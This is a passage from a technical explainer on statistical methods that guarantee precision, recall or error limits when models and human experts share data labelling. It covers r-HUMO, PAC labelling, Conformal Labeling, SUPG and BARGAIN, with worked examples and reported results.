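The argument no longer holds once a person has checked every pair in a subset. The system then replaces its estimate for that subset with the actual number of matches and calculates new bounds for the rest of the pool. Each new bound has its own chance of being wrong, and the system stops as soon as one is favourable enough. On Abt-Buy at 0.95, the review zone is equivalent to 171 full subsets, so the system could recalculate the bounds many times. The errors in successive bounds overlap heavily, so the extra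 risk is probably modest, but Hou and colleagues don't calculate it. r-HUMO doesn't use one of the tests that remain valid however often they are repeated.

A poor initial estimate is a more serious problem. Suppose the rejected pairs in the example contain 420 matches instead of at most 350. The system would still stop after finding 245, with a recall of 0.84. By then, a person might have found more matches than expected in several subsets, which would suggest that neighbouring subsets also hold more. But the published update subtracts every match found from the estimated number remaining, so extra matches in one subset lower the estimate for the rest of the pool instead of raising it for the neighbours.

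HUMO's curve fitting is another reason for caution, because it can miss a dip in the match share. Chen and colleagues first have a person label evenly spaced subsets, then test the curve on the subset midway between two labelled ones. If the prediction is close enough, they label nothing more in that gap, even if the match share dips elsewhere in it. Otherwise, they add the middle subset to the data and test both halves, continuing until the curve passes in every gap or the labelling reaches its limit.

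r-HUMO has the same kind of limit, at 5 per cent of subsets, and in most runs the labelling came very close to it. If r-HUMO fits its curve in the same way, it often began ranking pairs with a curve that hadn't yet passed its own test.

### Eighteen successes in twenty runs

The experiments provide some evidence that the bounds work in practice. The table gives average precision and recall, and the number of runs that met the required quality.

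| Pool | Both targets | Average precision | Average recall | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.85 | 0.910 | 0.866 | 20 |
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.90 | 0.925 | 0.915 | 20 |
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.963 | 19 |
| Abt-Buy | 0.85 | 0.964 | 0.872 | 20 |
| Abt-Buy | 0.90 | 0.965 | 0.911 | 20 |
| Abt-Buy | 0.95 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 18 |
| Songs | 0.85 | 0.968 | 0.942 | 18 |
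| Songs | 0.90 | 0.969 | 0.966 | 18 |
| Songs | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 18 |

The success rate is exactly 90 per cent in eight of the 20 settings (once on Abt-Buy and at all seven levels on Songs), although Hou and colleagues write that the rates "consistently exceed" 90 per cent.

Twenty runs are too few to establish such a rate. At 95 per cent confidence, 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate from 68 to 99 per cent, and even 20 successes are compatible with a rate as low as 83 per cent. HUMO's sampling search, which uses the same kind of bound, met its recall target of 0.95 in only 76 of 100 runs on DBLP-Scholar. r-HUMO's 19 successes in 20 runs in that setting suggest that it does better, perhaps because a person labelled at least 3 per cent of the subsets to fit its curve, compared with at least 1 per cent for HUMO.

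The results better support a weaker guarantee, an 80 per cent chance of meeting both targets together, which is all that a θ of 0.9 ensures. The 11 settings with 20 successes are good evidence for this weaker guarantee.

Also in r-HUMO's favour, the results usually exceeded the targets, as one would expect from cautious bounds. The most convincing evidence is recall on Songs. High precision on Abt-Buy is weaker evidence, because the machine's first labels already had a precision of 0.948. When the target was 0.95, average recall on Abt-Buy exceeded it by less than one match.

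Individual runs can also fail badly when the average is high. On Songs at the 0.80 level, precision averaged 0.966 and recall 0.896, but two runs fell below 0.80 on at least one measure. Those runs must have been at least nine percentage points below average on that measure. They may have had badly fitted curves, possibly in the range where monotonicity fails. If the same two runs failed at every level, the seven results for Songs are one result repeated, and combining them into 126 successes out of 140 would greatly overstate the evidence.

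### Better machine scores since 2018

r-HUMO's experiments used a weighted average of text similarities as the machine score. Language models now separate matches from non-matches much better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters for the task. The best F1 was 0.949 on Abt-Buy and 0.955 on DBLP-Scholar. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 0.872 and 0.874 without task-specific training. The support vector machine that Chen and colleagues tried in 2017 scored 0.40 and 0.81.

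Scores are higher still on records from OpenSanctions, a database of people and companies under sanctions. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) reports F1 of 98 to 99 per cent for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.2 Pro, which suggests that better models can add little to these scores. The paper concludes that further gains are more likely to come from filtering, clustering and human review of uncertain pairs than from better prompts.

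The Abt-Buy and DBLP-Scholar scores don't apply directly to r-HUMO's pools, which have more non-matches for each match. According to *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025), the usual Abt-Buy benchmark has 1,028 matches and 8,547 non-matches, or about eight non-matches per match. r-HUMO's Abt-Buy pool has 288 non-matches per match. A model with an F1 of 0.949 on the benchmark could have a precision of about 0.35 to 0.95 on the larger pool, depending on how hard the additional non-matches are to distinguish from matches.

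Karapiperis and colleagues criticise an earlier test of language models for using pre-filtered pairs, because such a test doesn't measure how well a model handles the many uncertain pairs that arise when a system has to find the candidates itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that language models' original training data may have included public benchmarks, which would inflate the scores.

If a model has to be trained for the task, the training also requires human labels. Zhang and colleagues used up to 10,000 labelled pairs from DBLP-Scholar to train and tune each model, nearly twice as many as r-HUMO needed to label the whole pool at targets of 0.90.

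With a better machine score, a person would need to make far fewer checks to meet a precision target. Suppose a model declares 1,200 matches on r-HUMO's Abt-Buy pool, of which 1,000 are right and 200 are false. It misses the other 85 true matches. A reliable person could check all 1,200 in ten hours and remove every false match. Recall would still be 0.92, so the finished labelling would meet precision and recall targets of 0.90 with 1,200 checks instead of r-HUMO's 26,126.

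But a user with a new pool wouldn't know that recall was 0.92. Suppose the 85 missed matches are scattered among 300,000 rejected pairs, and a person checks a random 8,000 of them and finds three. At 95 per cent confidence, there could be up to about 290 missed matches, so the user could claim only that recall is at least 0.78. To show that recall is at least 0.90, the person would have to check far more pairs, or the score would have to place the missed matches close to the boundary, where a person could find them.

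A cross-encoder, a language model that reads both records together, returns a match probability that r-HUMO can use to sort the pairs. Generative models usually answer only "yes" or "no", which would split the pairs into two groups with no order within them. Zhang and colleagues note that the probability a model assigns to the word "yes" can serve as a score. For r-HUMO, the actual share of matches would then have to rise with that probability, and a high F1 doesn't ensure that it does.

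## Auto-labelling with a bound on the error rate

Many people who label data want a low error rate rather than separate precision and recall targets. This is usually true of someone who sorts a million photographs into a thousand categories to train an image classifier. Auto-labelling systems aim for a low error rate by having a model label the items it is confident about and people label the rest.

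A limit of 5 per cent can refer to two different error rates:

error among auto-labelled items = wrong machine labels / items the machine labelled

error over the whole dataset = wrong labels / all items

Coverage is the share of items that the machine labels. If people label the rest without mistakes, the error rate over the whole dataset equals the coverage multiplied by the error rate among auto-labelled items. If the machine labelled a tenth of the items and got half of those wrong, the overall error rate would therefore be only 5 per cent.

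### Train, set a threshold, label, repeat

Commercial labelling services limit the error among auto-labelled items. AWS's *Automate data labeling* describes how Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth, which no longer accepts new customers, does this:

1. People label a random sample, which the system divides into a training set and a validation set.
2. The system trains a model and uses the validation set to find a confidence threshold above which enough of the model's labels are right.
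3. The model labels every remaining item above the threshold, and those items leave the pool.
4. People label some of the low-confidence items, the system retrains the model on the larger training set, and the cycle repeats.

For image and text classification, the service aims for at least 95 per cent accuracy, and customers can't change that figure. The validation set takes up 10 per cent of any dataset with more than 5,000 items. For the Abt-Buy pool, that would be about 31,300 pairs, more than r-HUMO needed in total to reach precision and recall of 0.90.

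Commercial services publish little about how they work, so Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analysed a general version of the loop. In each round, it chooses the lowest threshold for which

estimated error above the threshold + safety margin ≤ ε,

where ε is the error limit and the margin is a multiple of a standard deviation. The loop also discards the validation items above the threshold, so that the rest still represent the items left in the pool.

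The loop can label far more items than any one of its models could. In one test, the pool consisted of two concentric circles of points, one for each class, and the model could only separate them with a straight line. A line through the centre splits both circles in half, so half its labels are wrong. But the points farthest from the line all belong to the outer circle, so the labels are right for those on the side labelled as the outer class. With an error limit of 1 per cent, a single model trained by active learning labelled about 25 per cent of the pool and abstained on the rest, where its confidence was too low. The loop labelled nearly all of the pool with less than 1 per cent error, because it could remove the points it had labelled and draw a new line through the rest.

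### The cost of validation

Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that about 1/ε² validation labels in each round, where ε is the error limit, are enough to keep the true error close to the estimate. Ignoring constants, that is 400 labels for a limit of 5 per cent and 10,000 for a limit of 1 per cent. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, below which there is at least a one-in-four chance that the true error exceeds the estimate by more than ε.

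The lower bound also depends on the variance of the errors, which is small when errors are rare. A checker may need only on the order of 1/ε labels to certify a single zone chosen in advance. The 59 clean checks in the earlier example certify a zone as 95 per cent correct, and 299 would certify it as 99 per cent correct. The general result requires more labels because it covers every model and threshold the loop might choose.

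The table gives average results from three tests, with and without a safety margin. The first used synthetic points, the second sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the third sorted images from Tiny-ImageNet into 200 categories.

| Test | Error limit | Validation labels | No margin: error | No margin: coverage | With margin: error | With margin: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
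| Synthetic points | 1% | 400 | 1.97% | 94% | 1.65% | 93% |
| Synthetic points | 1% | 2,000 | 1.28% | 97% | 0.54% | 97% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 200 | 4.77% | 83% | 2.28% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 1,000 | 4.67% | 93% | 1.64% | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 6,000 | 14.18% | 17% | 10.61% | 10% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10% | 10,000 | 13.42% | 44% | 8.97% | 32% |

Without a margin, the loop tends to choose thresholds that pass only by luck, because it takes the lowest one that passes. The problem was worst on Tiny-ImageNet, probably because the system sets a separate threshold for each category, and 10,000 validation labels come to only about 50 per category. Adding the margin brought the error below the limit, but people then had to supply 10,000 validation labels and up to 10,000 training labels for the machine to label a third of the images.

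Coverage also depends on how well the confidence score separates right labels from wrong ones. In *Pearls from Pebbles*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran one round of auto-labelling on small photographs with a model that was right 55 per cent of the time. With the model's own probabilities as scores and an error limit of 5 per cent, the system labelled 2.9 per cent of the photographs and got 10 per cent of those wrong. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, raised coverage only to 4.9 per cent, and 14 per cent of those labels were wrong. The correction makes probabilities more realistic on average, but right and wrong labels still had similar scores.

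The paper's own method, Colander, uses half of the validation data to train a new confidence score that maximises coverage while penalising errors, and the other half to set the threshold. In the same test, Colander labelled 50 per cent of the photographs with an error rate of 3.4 per cent.

### PAC labelling

In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic dispense with the loop. Their method, PAC labelling, starts with an existing model and limits the error over the whole dataset:

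P(wrong labels / all items ≤ ε) ≥ θ

The dataset is fixed, and the probability comes only from the random choice of which items an expert checks. The guarantee therefore requires no assumption about where the data came from, but it does assume the expert is always right.

The model gives every item a label and an uncertainty score. Let L(u) be the number of items that the model mislabels with an uncertainty of u or less, divided by the number of items in the whole dataset. The method then works as follows:

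1. An expert labels a random sample of the dataset.
2. From the sample, the system calculates an upper confidence bound on L(u) for every possible threshold u.
3. Starting with the most certain items, it finds the first threshold at which the bound exceeds ε.
4. The expert labels every item at or above that threshold, and the model's labels stand for the rest, except where the expert has already labelled an item in the sample.

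Suppose a dataset has 10,000 items in five bands of 2,000, and the expert labels a random 1,000. For simplicity, assume that the error rates in the sample equal the true rates. The bounds below use the normal approximation at 95 per cent confidence.

| Band, most certain first | Wrong model labels | L at the end of the band | Upper bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
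| 3 | 250 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 900 | 0.175 | 0.195 |

If ε is 0.05 and items are assigned in whole bands, the model labels the first three bands and the expert labels the other two. The expert also labels the sample, which includes about 600 items from the first three bands, so the expert labels 4,600 of the 10,000 items in total. About 315 errors remain, or 3 per cent of the dataset, but the error rate among the 5,400 machine-labelled items is 5.8 per cent.

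### Why testing many thresholds does no harm

To prove this, let u* be the lowest uncertainty at which L actually exceeds ε. L never falls as u rises, because accepting more machine labels can't remove an error. The model labels only the items below the threshold, so any threshold up to u* is safe.

The system can break the limit only by going past u*, which requires an upper bound of ε or less at u*, where the true value is above ε. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is wrong in this way at most 5 per cent of the time, so the whole procedure fails at most 5 per cent of the time.

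The system may calculate thousands of bounds, and many of them could be wrong, but the proof only requires the bound at u* to be correct. Since u* depends on the dataset and the model, not on the sample, the method needs no correction for testing many thresholds.

The user would need such a correction if they kept enlarging the sample until the result looked good, like the checker in the earlier example who stops at the first success. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a version of PAC labelling whose bounds stay valid however often the user looks at the results.

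The proof would also fail if applied to the error rate among auto-labelled items, because that rate can fall as the threshold rises. For example, if 6 of the first 100 machine labels are wrong and 9 of the next 900 are wrong, the rate drops from 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Safe and unsafe thresholds can therefore alternate, so a search that correctly rejects one unsafe threshold may still accept another by chance.

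HUMO has to assume monotonicity, but in PAC labelling monotonicity follows from counting errors. A poor uncertainty score gives the expert more work, but the guarantee still holds.

### Expert labels saved

Candès and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times with ε at 0.05 and θ at 0.95. The last column of the table gives the 95th percentile, across runs, of the error over the whole dataset.

| Task | Model's error on its own | Expert labels saved | Error in 95% of runs, at most |
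|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |

GPT-4o labelled the texts, and ResNet-152, an older image classifier, labelled the photographs. The language models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably save more.

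The savings depend on more than the model's accuracy. The models for misinformation and ImageNet had similar error rates, but the savings on ImageNet were more than three times as large. One likely reason is that ResNet-152's confidence scores came from its output probabilities, while GPT-4o generated its scores as text.

A fixed cutoff is simpler, but its results are hard to predict. Accepting every label with an uncertainty below 0.1 saved 63 per cent of the expert labels on the global warming data, but the error was 10 per cent. On ImageNet, the same cutoff saved about as many labels as PAC labelling, with an error of 3.2 per cent. A user would have to check a sample to know which result to expect.

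Combining two models can save more expert labels than using either alone. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8 per cent, while a router that chose between their answers for each article saved 42 per cent. The router is trained on a small set of expert-labelled articles to minimise the expected number of articles that the expert must label. Choosing the more accurate model for each article would be less effective, because a model that is always right but whose uncertainty is always high would still leave every article to the expert.

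Some of the gain may come from the new uncertainty score the system trained at the same time, rather than from routing. Better scores can help even with a single model. In a separate test, adjusting GPT-4o's uncertainty by type of news source raised the saving on political bias labelling from 14 to 17 per cent.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to three labellers. A fast model labels the easiest items, a slower reasoning model labels the moderately uncertain ones, and a person labels the rest. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut labelling costs by 79 per cent compared with using only people, while the error stayed below 5 per cent.

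The proof is less secure with two thresholds. Moving an item from the reasoning model to the fast one increases the error only if the reasoning model is better on such items, so monotonicity no longer follows from counting alone. The error also first exceeds ε at many pairs of thresholds instead of at a single u*. HyPAC searches all the pairs and takes the cheapest one that passes, so it has more than one chance to accept an unsafe pair. The estimates for neighbouring pairs are closely related, so the extra risk may be small.

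### A limit on the labels that the machine keeps

PAC labelling is unsuitable for someone who wants to use the machine's labels without paying an expert to label everything else. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, instead limit the error among the labels that the system accepts. Their method, Conformal Labeling, controls the false labelling rate:

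FLR = average of (wrong accepted labels / accepted labels)

The average is over repeated random draws of the data. Items the system doesn't accept can go to a person or a stronger model, or stay unlabelled.

The method starts with n items labelled by a person, n₀ of which the model got wrong. Each new label from the model receives a p-value, roughly the share of those n₀ mistakes with a lower uncertainty score. A p-value of 0.06 means that the new label has a lower uncertainty score than 94 per cent of the known mistakes. Methods that compare a new item's score with those of labelled items in this way are called conformal. They don't assume a particular distribution of scores, but the labelled items must be representative of the new ones.

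Suppose there are m new labels, and j of them have a p-value of t or less. The system estimates how many of those j are wrong and accepts the largest group for which

m × (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) × t ≤ ε × j.

In the five-band example, the model made 175 mistakes on 1,000 human-labelled items, and we assume for simplicity that there are 10,000 new ones. The first two bands contain 4,000 labels and about 6 per cent of the model's mistakes. An estimated 100 of these labels are wrong, and a 5 per cent limit allows 200, so the system accepts both bands. Adding the third band raises the estimate to about 350, above the new limit of 300. Conformal Labeling therefore accepts only 4,000 labels, whereas PAC labelling accepted 6,000.

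The fraction (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) estimates the model's overall error rate. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, on which the rule is based, omits this fraction and so allows for every label being wrong. In the example, the standard procedure would reject even the first band. In one test on mathematics problems, it accepted 0.1 per cent of the correct labels, while the corrected procedure accepted 95 per cent. But the model's initial error rate was only 6.6 per cent, so the system had to remove few labels to meet the 5 per cent limit.

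Conformal Labeling limits the average error rate across runs, which is a weaker guarantee than PAC labelling's limit on the chance that the error rate is too high. With a 5 per cent limit, Conformal Labeling can accept every new label if the person finds no mistakes among 19 items. A model with a true error rate of 10 per cent would pass this test 13.5 per cent of the time. The guarantee permits this as long as error rates in other runs are low enough to keep the average within the limit. Ensuring at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit would take 59 checks with no mistakes, instead of 19.

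The guarantee also covers only one round of selection. After the first round, the remaining items are no longer a random sample of the original pool, and limiting the average error in each round doesn't guarantee the same limit for all rounds combined. When Huang and colleagues used their rule inside the auto-labelling loop on handwritten digits, the error was 5.6 per cent, above the limit of 5 per cent. Colander kept the error to 3.5 per cent but labelled only 84 per cent of the digits, while their rule labelled 94 per cent.

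### A low error rate can hide every missed match

Neither error limit prevents low recall when positives are rare. For example, labelling every Abt-Buy pair a non-match would meet a 1 per cent limit under either definition, but recall would be zero.

If a share π of the items are positive, and every error could be a missed positive, a limit of ε over the whole dataset guarantees only that

recall ≥ 1 − ε/π.

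For DBLP-Scholar, where π is 0.053, an error limit of 5 per cent guarantees a recall of only 0.05, and a limit of 1 per cent guarantees 0.81. For Abt-Buy, guaranteeing a recall of 0.95 would require an error limit of about 0.017 per cent. It is as impractical to confirm such a low error rate by random checks as it is to sample the rejected pairs directly.

Limiting the error separately within groups can control precision but not recall. Huang and colleagues show that Conformal Labeling can limit error this way if every item's group is known. In entity resolution, a user could apply it to only the pairs that the model labels as matches, which would limit the average share of false matches and so control precision. Controlling recall this way would require grouping the pairs by whether they truly match, which is unknown before labelling.

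Errors in rare categories can matter a lot even when the task isn't to separate positives from negatives. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) studies wildlife records from Kenya that determine payments for conservation. The original labels gave a biodiversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts checked them. Mistaking cattle for lions adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common species may hardly change the score. The paper's method therefore directs checks to the labels that contribute most to the uncertainty in the score. It can also bound recall for a single species.

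*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) limits the long-run error within each true category for cells in tissue images. The system lists the types each cell could plausibly be, and labels the cell automatically only if the list has at most one type. An expert reviews a random tenth of each batch, and the system uses the results to adjust how readily it rules out each type. But random review yields few examples of a rare type. For example, a random tenth of the Abt-Buy pool would contain about 31,300 pairs but only about 108 matches.

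In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues limit the share of the model's errors that go unchecked, rather than the share of all items that are wrong. An expert checks every item below a confidence threshold and a random fraction of those above it. Each error found above the threshold raises it, so that the expert checks more items, and each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

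This limit can act as a recall target. If the model calls every pair a non-match, its errors are the true matches, so missing at most 5 per cent of them means a recall of at least 0.95. The guarantee again holds on average, and it is looser when errors are few. With random checks on a tenth of the pairs above the threshold and a step size of 0.05, the average share of missed matches on Abt-Buy could be up to 2.8 percentage points above the 5 per cent limit. The random checks alone could cover up to 31,300 pairs.

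## SUPG and BARGAIN: thresholds that meet a precision or recall target

Database researchers have worked directly on precision and recall targets, often because they were searching for rare items. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) describes biologists at Stanford who had nine months of video of flowering bushes, or about 1.4 billion frames, and wanted every frame with a hummingbird in it. Fewer than one frame in a thousand had one. A cheap model, called the proxy, can give every frame a machine score, but reliable labels have to come from an oracle, which costs far more and may be a person or a large model.

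The paper's method, SUPG, lets the user set one target, T. In a precision-target query, precision must be at least T and recall should be as high as possible. A recall-target query swaps the two. The biologists needed a recall of at least 0.90 and hoped for a precision above 0.20. The user also sets a maximum number of oracle labels and a failure probability δ, which is one minus the confidence level θ.

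The oracle labels a sample, and SUPG uses those labels to choose a threshold. It returns every item above the threshold, plus any positives the oracle found below it. SUPG has no review zone, so nobody checks most of the returned items.

### Allowing for sampling error

Earlier systems chose a threshold that met the target in the sample. When Kang and colleagues ran this method 100 times on each dataset with a precision target of 0.90, it missed the target in up to 75 per cent of runs, and precision was sometimes as low as 0.20. A threshold reused from older data could also miss its target. One set on clear photographs for a recall of 0.95 achieved only 0.54 on foggy ones.

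SUPG therefore requires a lower confidence bound on precision to exceed the target. If a share p of the n sampled items above a threshold are positive, the bound is

p − √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(2 ln(1/δ)).

With 96 positives among 100 items and δ at 0.05, the bound is 0.912, which meets a target of 0.90. SUPG tests a threshold at every hundredth sampled item, divides δ among the tests, and takes the lowest threshold that passes.

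The bound uses a normal approximation, as r-HUMO's bounds do, so it is guaranteed only as the sample size approaches infinity. It fails when the sample contains no errors, because p(1 − p) is then zero and the bound equals 1. If the target is 0.99 and the true precision is 0.98, a hundred sampled items will all be positive 13 per cent of the time, and the threshold will then pass however small δ is.

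For recall, SUPG raises the target to allow for sampling error. Suppose the recall target is 0.90 and a uniform sample of 1,000 items contains 100 positives. With δ at 0.05, the raised target is 0.987, so the threshold must include 99 of the 100 sampled positives. If the sample contained only 20 positives, the raised target would be above 1, which no threshold can meet.

### Sampling by the square root of the score

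SUPG finds more positives by sampling high-scoring items more often, then weights each sampled item to correct for this. An item that was twice as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling counts half as much.

Kang and colleagues proved that, for estimating the number of positives, sampling in proportion to the square root of the score is better than the natural choice of sampling in proportion to the score itself. Suppose 1 per cent of items have a score of 0.64, the rest have a score of 0.0001, and the scores are accurate probabilities. Sampling in proportion to the score draws only 1.5 per cent of the sample from the low-scoring items. Each positive found there counts as 65, so a single one can change the estimate greatly, and the variance is no lower than with uniform sampling. Square-root sampling draws 55 per cent of the sample from the low-scoring items, where each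 positive counts as only 1.8, and the variance is lower by a factor of 23.

Real scores may be badly wrong, so SUPG draws a tenth of the sample uniformly. For precision targets, it also uses half the labels to find an upper bound on the number of positives. If there are at most 1,000 positives and the target is 0.90, no threshold that accepts more than 1,111 items can meet the target, so SUPG can use the other half of the labels on the 1,111 highest-scoring items.

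The algorithm as printed leaves the weights out of its precision bound, which can make precision look too high. Suppose a threshold accepts 880 items with a score of 0.99 and 120 with a score of 0.10, and the scores are again accurate. The true precision is 0.883. Square-root sampling draws about 96 per cent of its items from the first group, so the unweighted precision in the sample averages 0.953. With a large enough sample, the threshold would probably pass a target of 0.90 even though it misses it.

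SUPG's main attraction is its low cost. One test was to find 50 photographs of hummingbirds among 50,000 images. At eight cents a label, 1,000 human labels cost $80, compared with $4,000 for labelling every image.

### Why both targets can need unlimited labels

A fixed number of labels may not be enough to meet a precision target and a recall target together. The labelled sample only helps SUPG choose a threshold. If the proxy ranks the items poorly, no threshold meets both targets, however accurately SUPG estimates the precision and recall at each threshold.

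Kang and colleagues therefore drop the limit on oracle labels for such queries. SUPG first finds a threshold that meets the recall target, and the oracle then checks every item above it. This removes all the false positives without losing any true positives.

In the five-subset example from the first section, a recall of 0.95 requires accepting the top three subsets. The oracle checks all 600 pairs and rejects 142, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.974. HUMO's three zones would need only 200 checks to meet precision and recall targets of 0.95, because the machine can accept the top two subsets unchecked. With a useless score, a recall of 0.95 would require returning about 95 per cent of the pool, so on Abt-Buy the oracle would have to check some 297,000 pairs.

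### BARGAIN: lowering the threshold one step at a time

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, replaced SUPG's approximation with a guarantee that holds for samples of any size. Their method, BARGAIN, also chooses its sample differently. For a precision target it works as follows:

1. It sets 20 candidate thresholds, each of which accepts another 5 per cent of the pool, and starts with the highest.
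2. It draws a random item from above the threshold, and the oracle labels it.
3. It tests whether the labels so far confirm that precision above the threshold is at least T. If they don't, it draws another item.
4. Once the test passes, it moves down to the next threshold, reusing earlier labels where it can.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the last threshold that passed.

Suppose the precision target is 0.90 in the five-subset example. Precision is 0.99 for the top subset, 0.945 for the top two and 0.763 for the top three. With enough labels, BARGAIN confirms the first two thresholds and uses the rest of its label budget trying to confirm the third. It accepts the top two subsets, which gives a recall of 0.804.

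BARGAIN doesn't have to divide δ among the 20 thresholds because it never goes past a threshold it hasn't confirmed. It can only return a threshold whose true precision is below the target if the highest such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. PAC labelling has similar protection because errors can only accumulate as its threshold moves.

Precision therefore doesn't have to fall steadily for the guarantee to hold. If it dips below the target and recovers at lower thresholds, BARGAIN stops at the dip and loses recall. Users can let it continue past a set number of failed thresholds, but must then divide δ accordingly.

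### A test that allows repeated looks

BARGAIN uses a test by the statisticians Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that works like a series of bets. An ordinary confidence bound would give BARGAIN many chances to pass by luck, because it tests the labels after every draw.

The test of a threshold works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets before each draw that the item will be positive. The odds are fair if precision is exactly T. If precision is lower, the gambler loses money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 1/δ dollars is at most δ. This limit covers the entire series of bets, so checking the gambler's money after every draw doesn't raise the chance of a wrong pass. The threshold passes when the money reaches 1/δ dollars.

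Let Yᵢ be 1 if the i-th item is positive and 0 if it is not, and let bᵢ be the size of the bet. After n draws the gambler has

K = (1 + b₁(Y₁ − T)) × (1 + b₂(Y₂ − T)) × … × (1 + bₙ(Yₙ − T)).

The size of each bet depends only on earlier draws:

bᵢ = the smaller of 3/(4T) and √(2 ln(2/δ) / (i · ln(i + 1) · v)),

where v is an estimate of the variance of the labels so far. Bets are larger when nearly all the labels agree.

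With T at 0.90 and δ at 0.10, the largest possible bet is 0.833. Each positive multiplies the money by 1.083, and each negative cuts it to a quarter. If every item is positive, the money passes ten dollars on the 29th draw. One negative raises the total to 48 draws. A conventional test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 22 positives in a row, so being able to check the result after every draw requires seven extra labels in the best case.

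The paper compares BARGAIN with a naive method based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. In the naive method, a threshold passes if

precision in the sample ≥ T + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)),

where α is δ divided by the number of thresholds. The margin depends only on n, so it is just as wide when every label is positive as when half of them are. For a single threshold with the same T and δ, the naive method would need 116 positives in a row. With 20 thresholds it would need 265.

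The naive method also samples uniformly from the whole pool, so only about 20 of 400 labels fall in the top 5 per cent, far too few to confirm any threshold there. In the experiments below, its recall on seven of the eight datasets almost exactly equalled the share of the pool that the oracle had labelled, apparently because it returned little beyond the positives in its own sample. On 855 game reviews, for example, 400 labels cover 47 per cent of the pool, and recall was 0.47.

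### Results on eight datasets

Zeighami and colleagues tested BARGAIN on SUPG's four real datasets and four new collections of text. For the new collections, the proxy was GPT-4o-mini and the oracle was GPT-4o, which cost more than 15 times as much. All targets were 0.90, with δ at 0.10. The precision and recall queries had a budget of 400 labels. The accuracy queries had no fixed budget, and the goal was to match the oracle on 90 per cent of items with as few oracle calls as possible. The figures are percentages averaged over 50 runs.

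| Dataset | Positives | Accuracy target: calls avoided, SUPG | Calls avoided, BARGAIN | Precision target: recall, SUPG | Recall, BARGAIN | Recall target: precision, SUPG | Precision, BARGAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 23 | 3 | 37 | 59 | 89 | 34 | 40 |
| Court opinions | 59 | 24 | 59 | 76 | 84 | 78 | 82 |
| Screenplays | 22 | 2 | 11 | 44 | 73 | 28 | 33 |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25 | 4 | 43 | 55 | 86 | 46 | 51 |
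| OntoNotes (text) | 2 | 74 | 99 | 49 | 88 | 13 | 28 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.1 | 85 | 99.9 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| TACRED (text) | 2 | 80 | 99 | 34 | 62 | 11 | 22 |
| Street video | 29 | 8 | 76 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 56 |

According to the paper's abstract, BARGAIN reduces cost by up to 86 per cent more than SUPG. This figure is relative and comes from the accuracy queries, where BARGAIN avoided about 65 per cent of oracle calls on average and SUPG about 35 per cent. BARGAIN therefore made a little over half as many calls as SUPG.

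The largest savings, on OntoNotes, ImageNet and TACRED, are the least informative, because a program that labelled every item in those datasets negative would be at least 97 per cent accurate without calling the oracle. The precision-target results are better evidence for BARGAIN because, with the same number of labels, it had higher recall than SUPG on every dataset.

SUPG met its targets on these datasets except for recall on OntoNotes. To test how badly it could fail, Zeighami and colleagues altered ImageNet by relabelling about 100 photographs with neighbouring scores as positive. In some cases, SUPG then missed its target in more than 75 per cent of runs, although the permitted failure rate, δ, was 10 per cent. If the new positives have very low scores, SUPG will rarely sample any of them. Of its 400 labels, the 40 drawn uniformly would include one only about 8 per cent of the time.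 The altered dataset is artificial, but a proxy that fails on one kind of item could produce a similar pattern.

### Why recall is so hard to guarantee

For recall, Zeighami and colleagues proved that a strict guarantee can make the result useless when positives are rare. Their result covers any method that draws k items independently, samples higher scores at least as often as lower ones, and returns everything above a threshold. If the method guarantees a recall target of 0.5 or more on every possible pool, then on a pool of n items with n⁺ positives

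P(precision ≤ n⁺/n) ≥ (1 − n⁺/n)ᵏ − δ.

A precision of n⁺/n is what the user would get by returning the whole pool.

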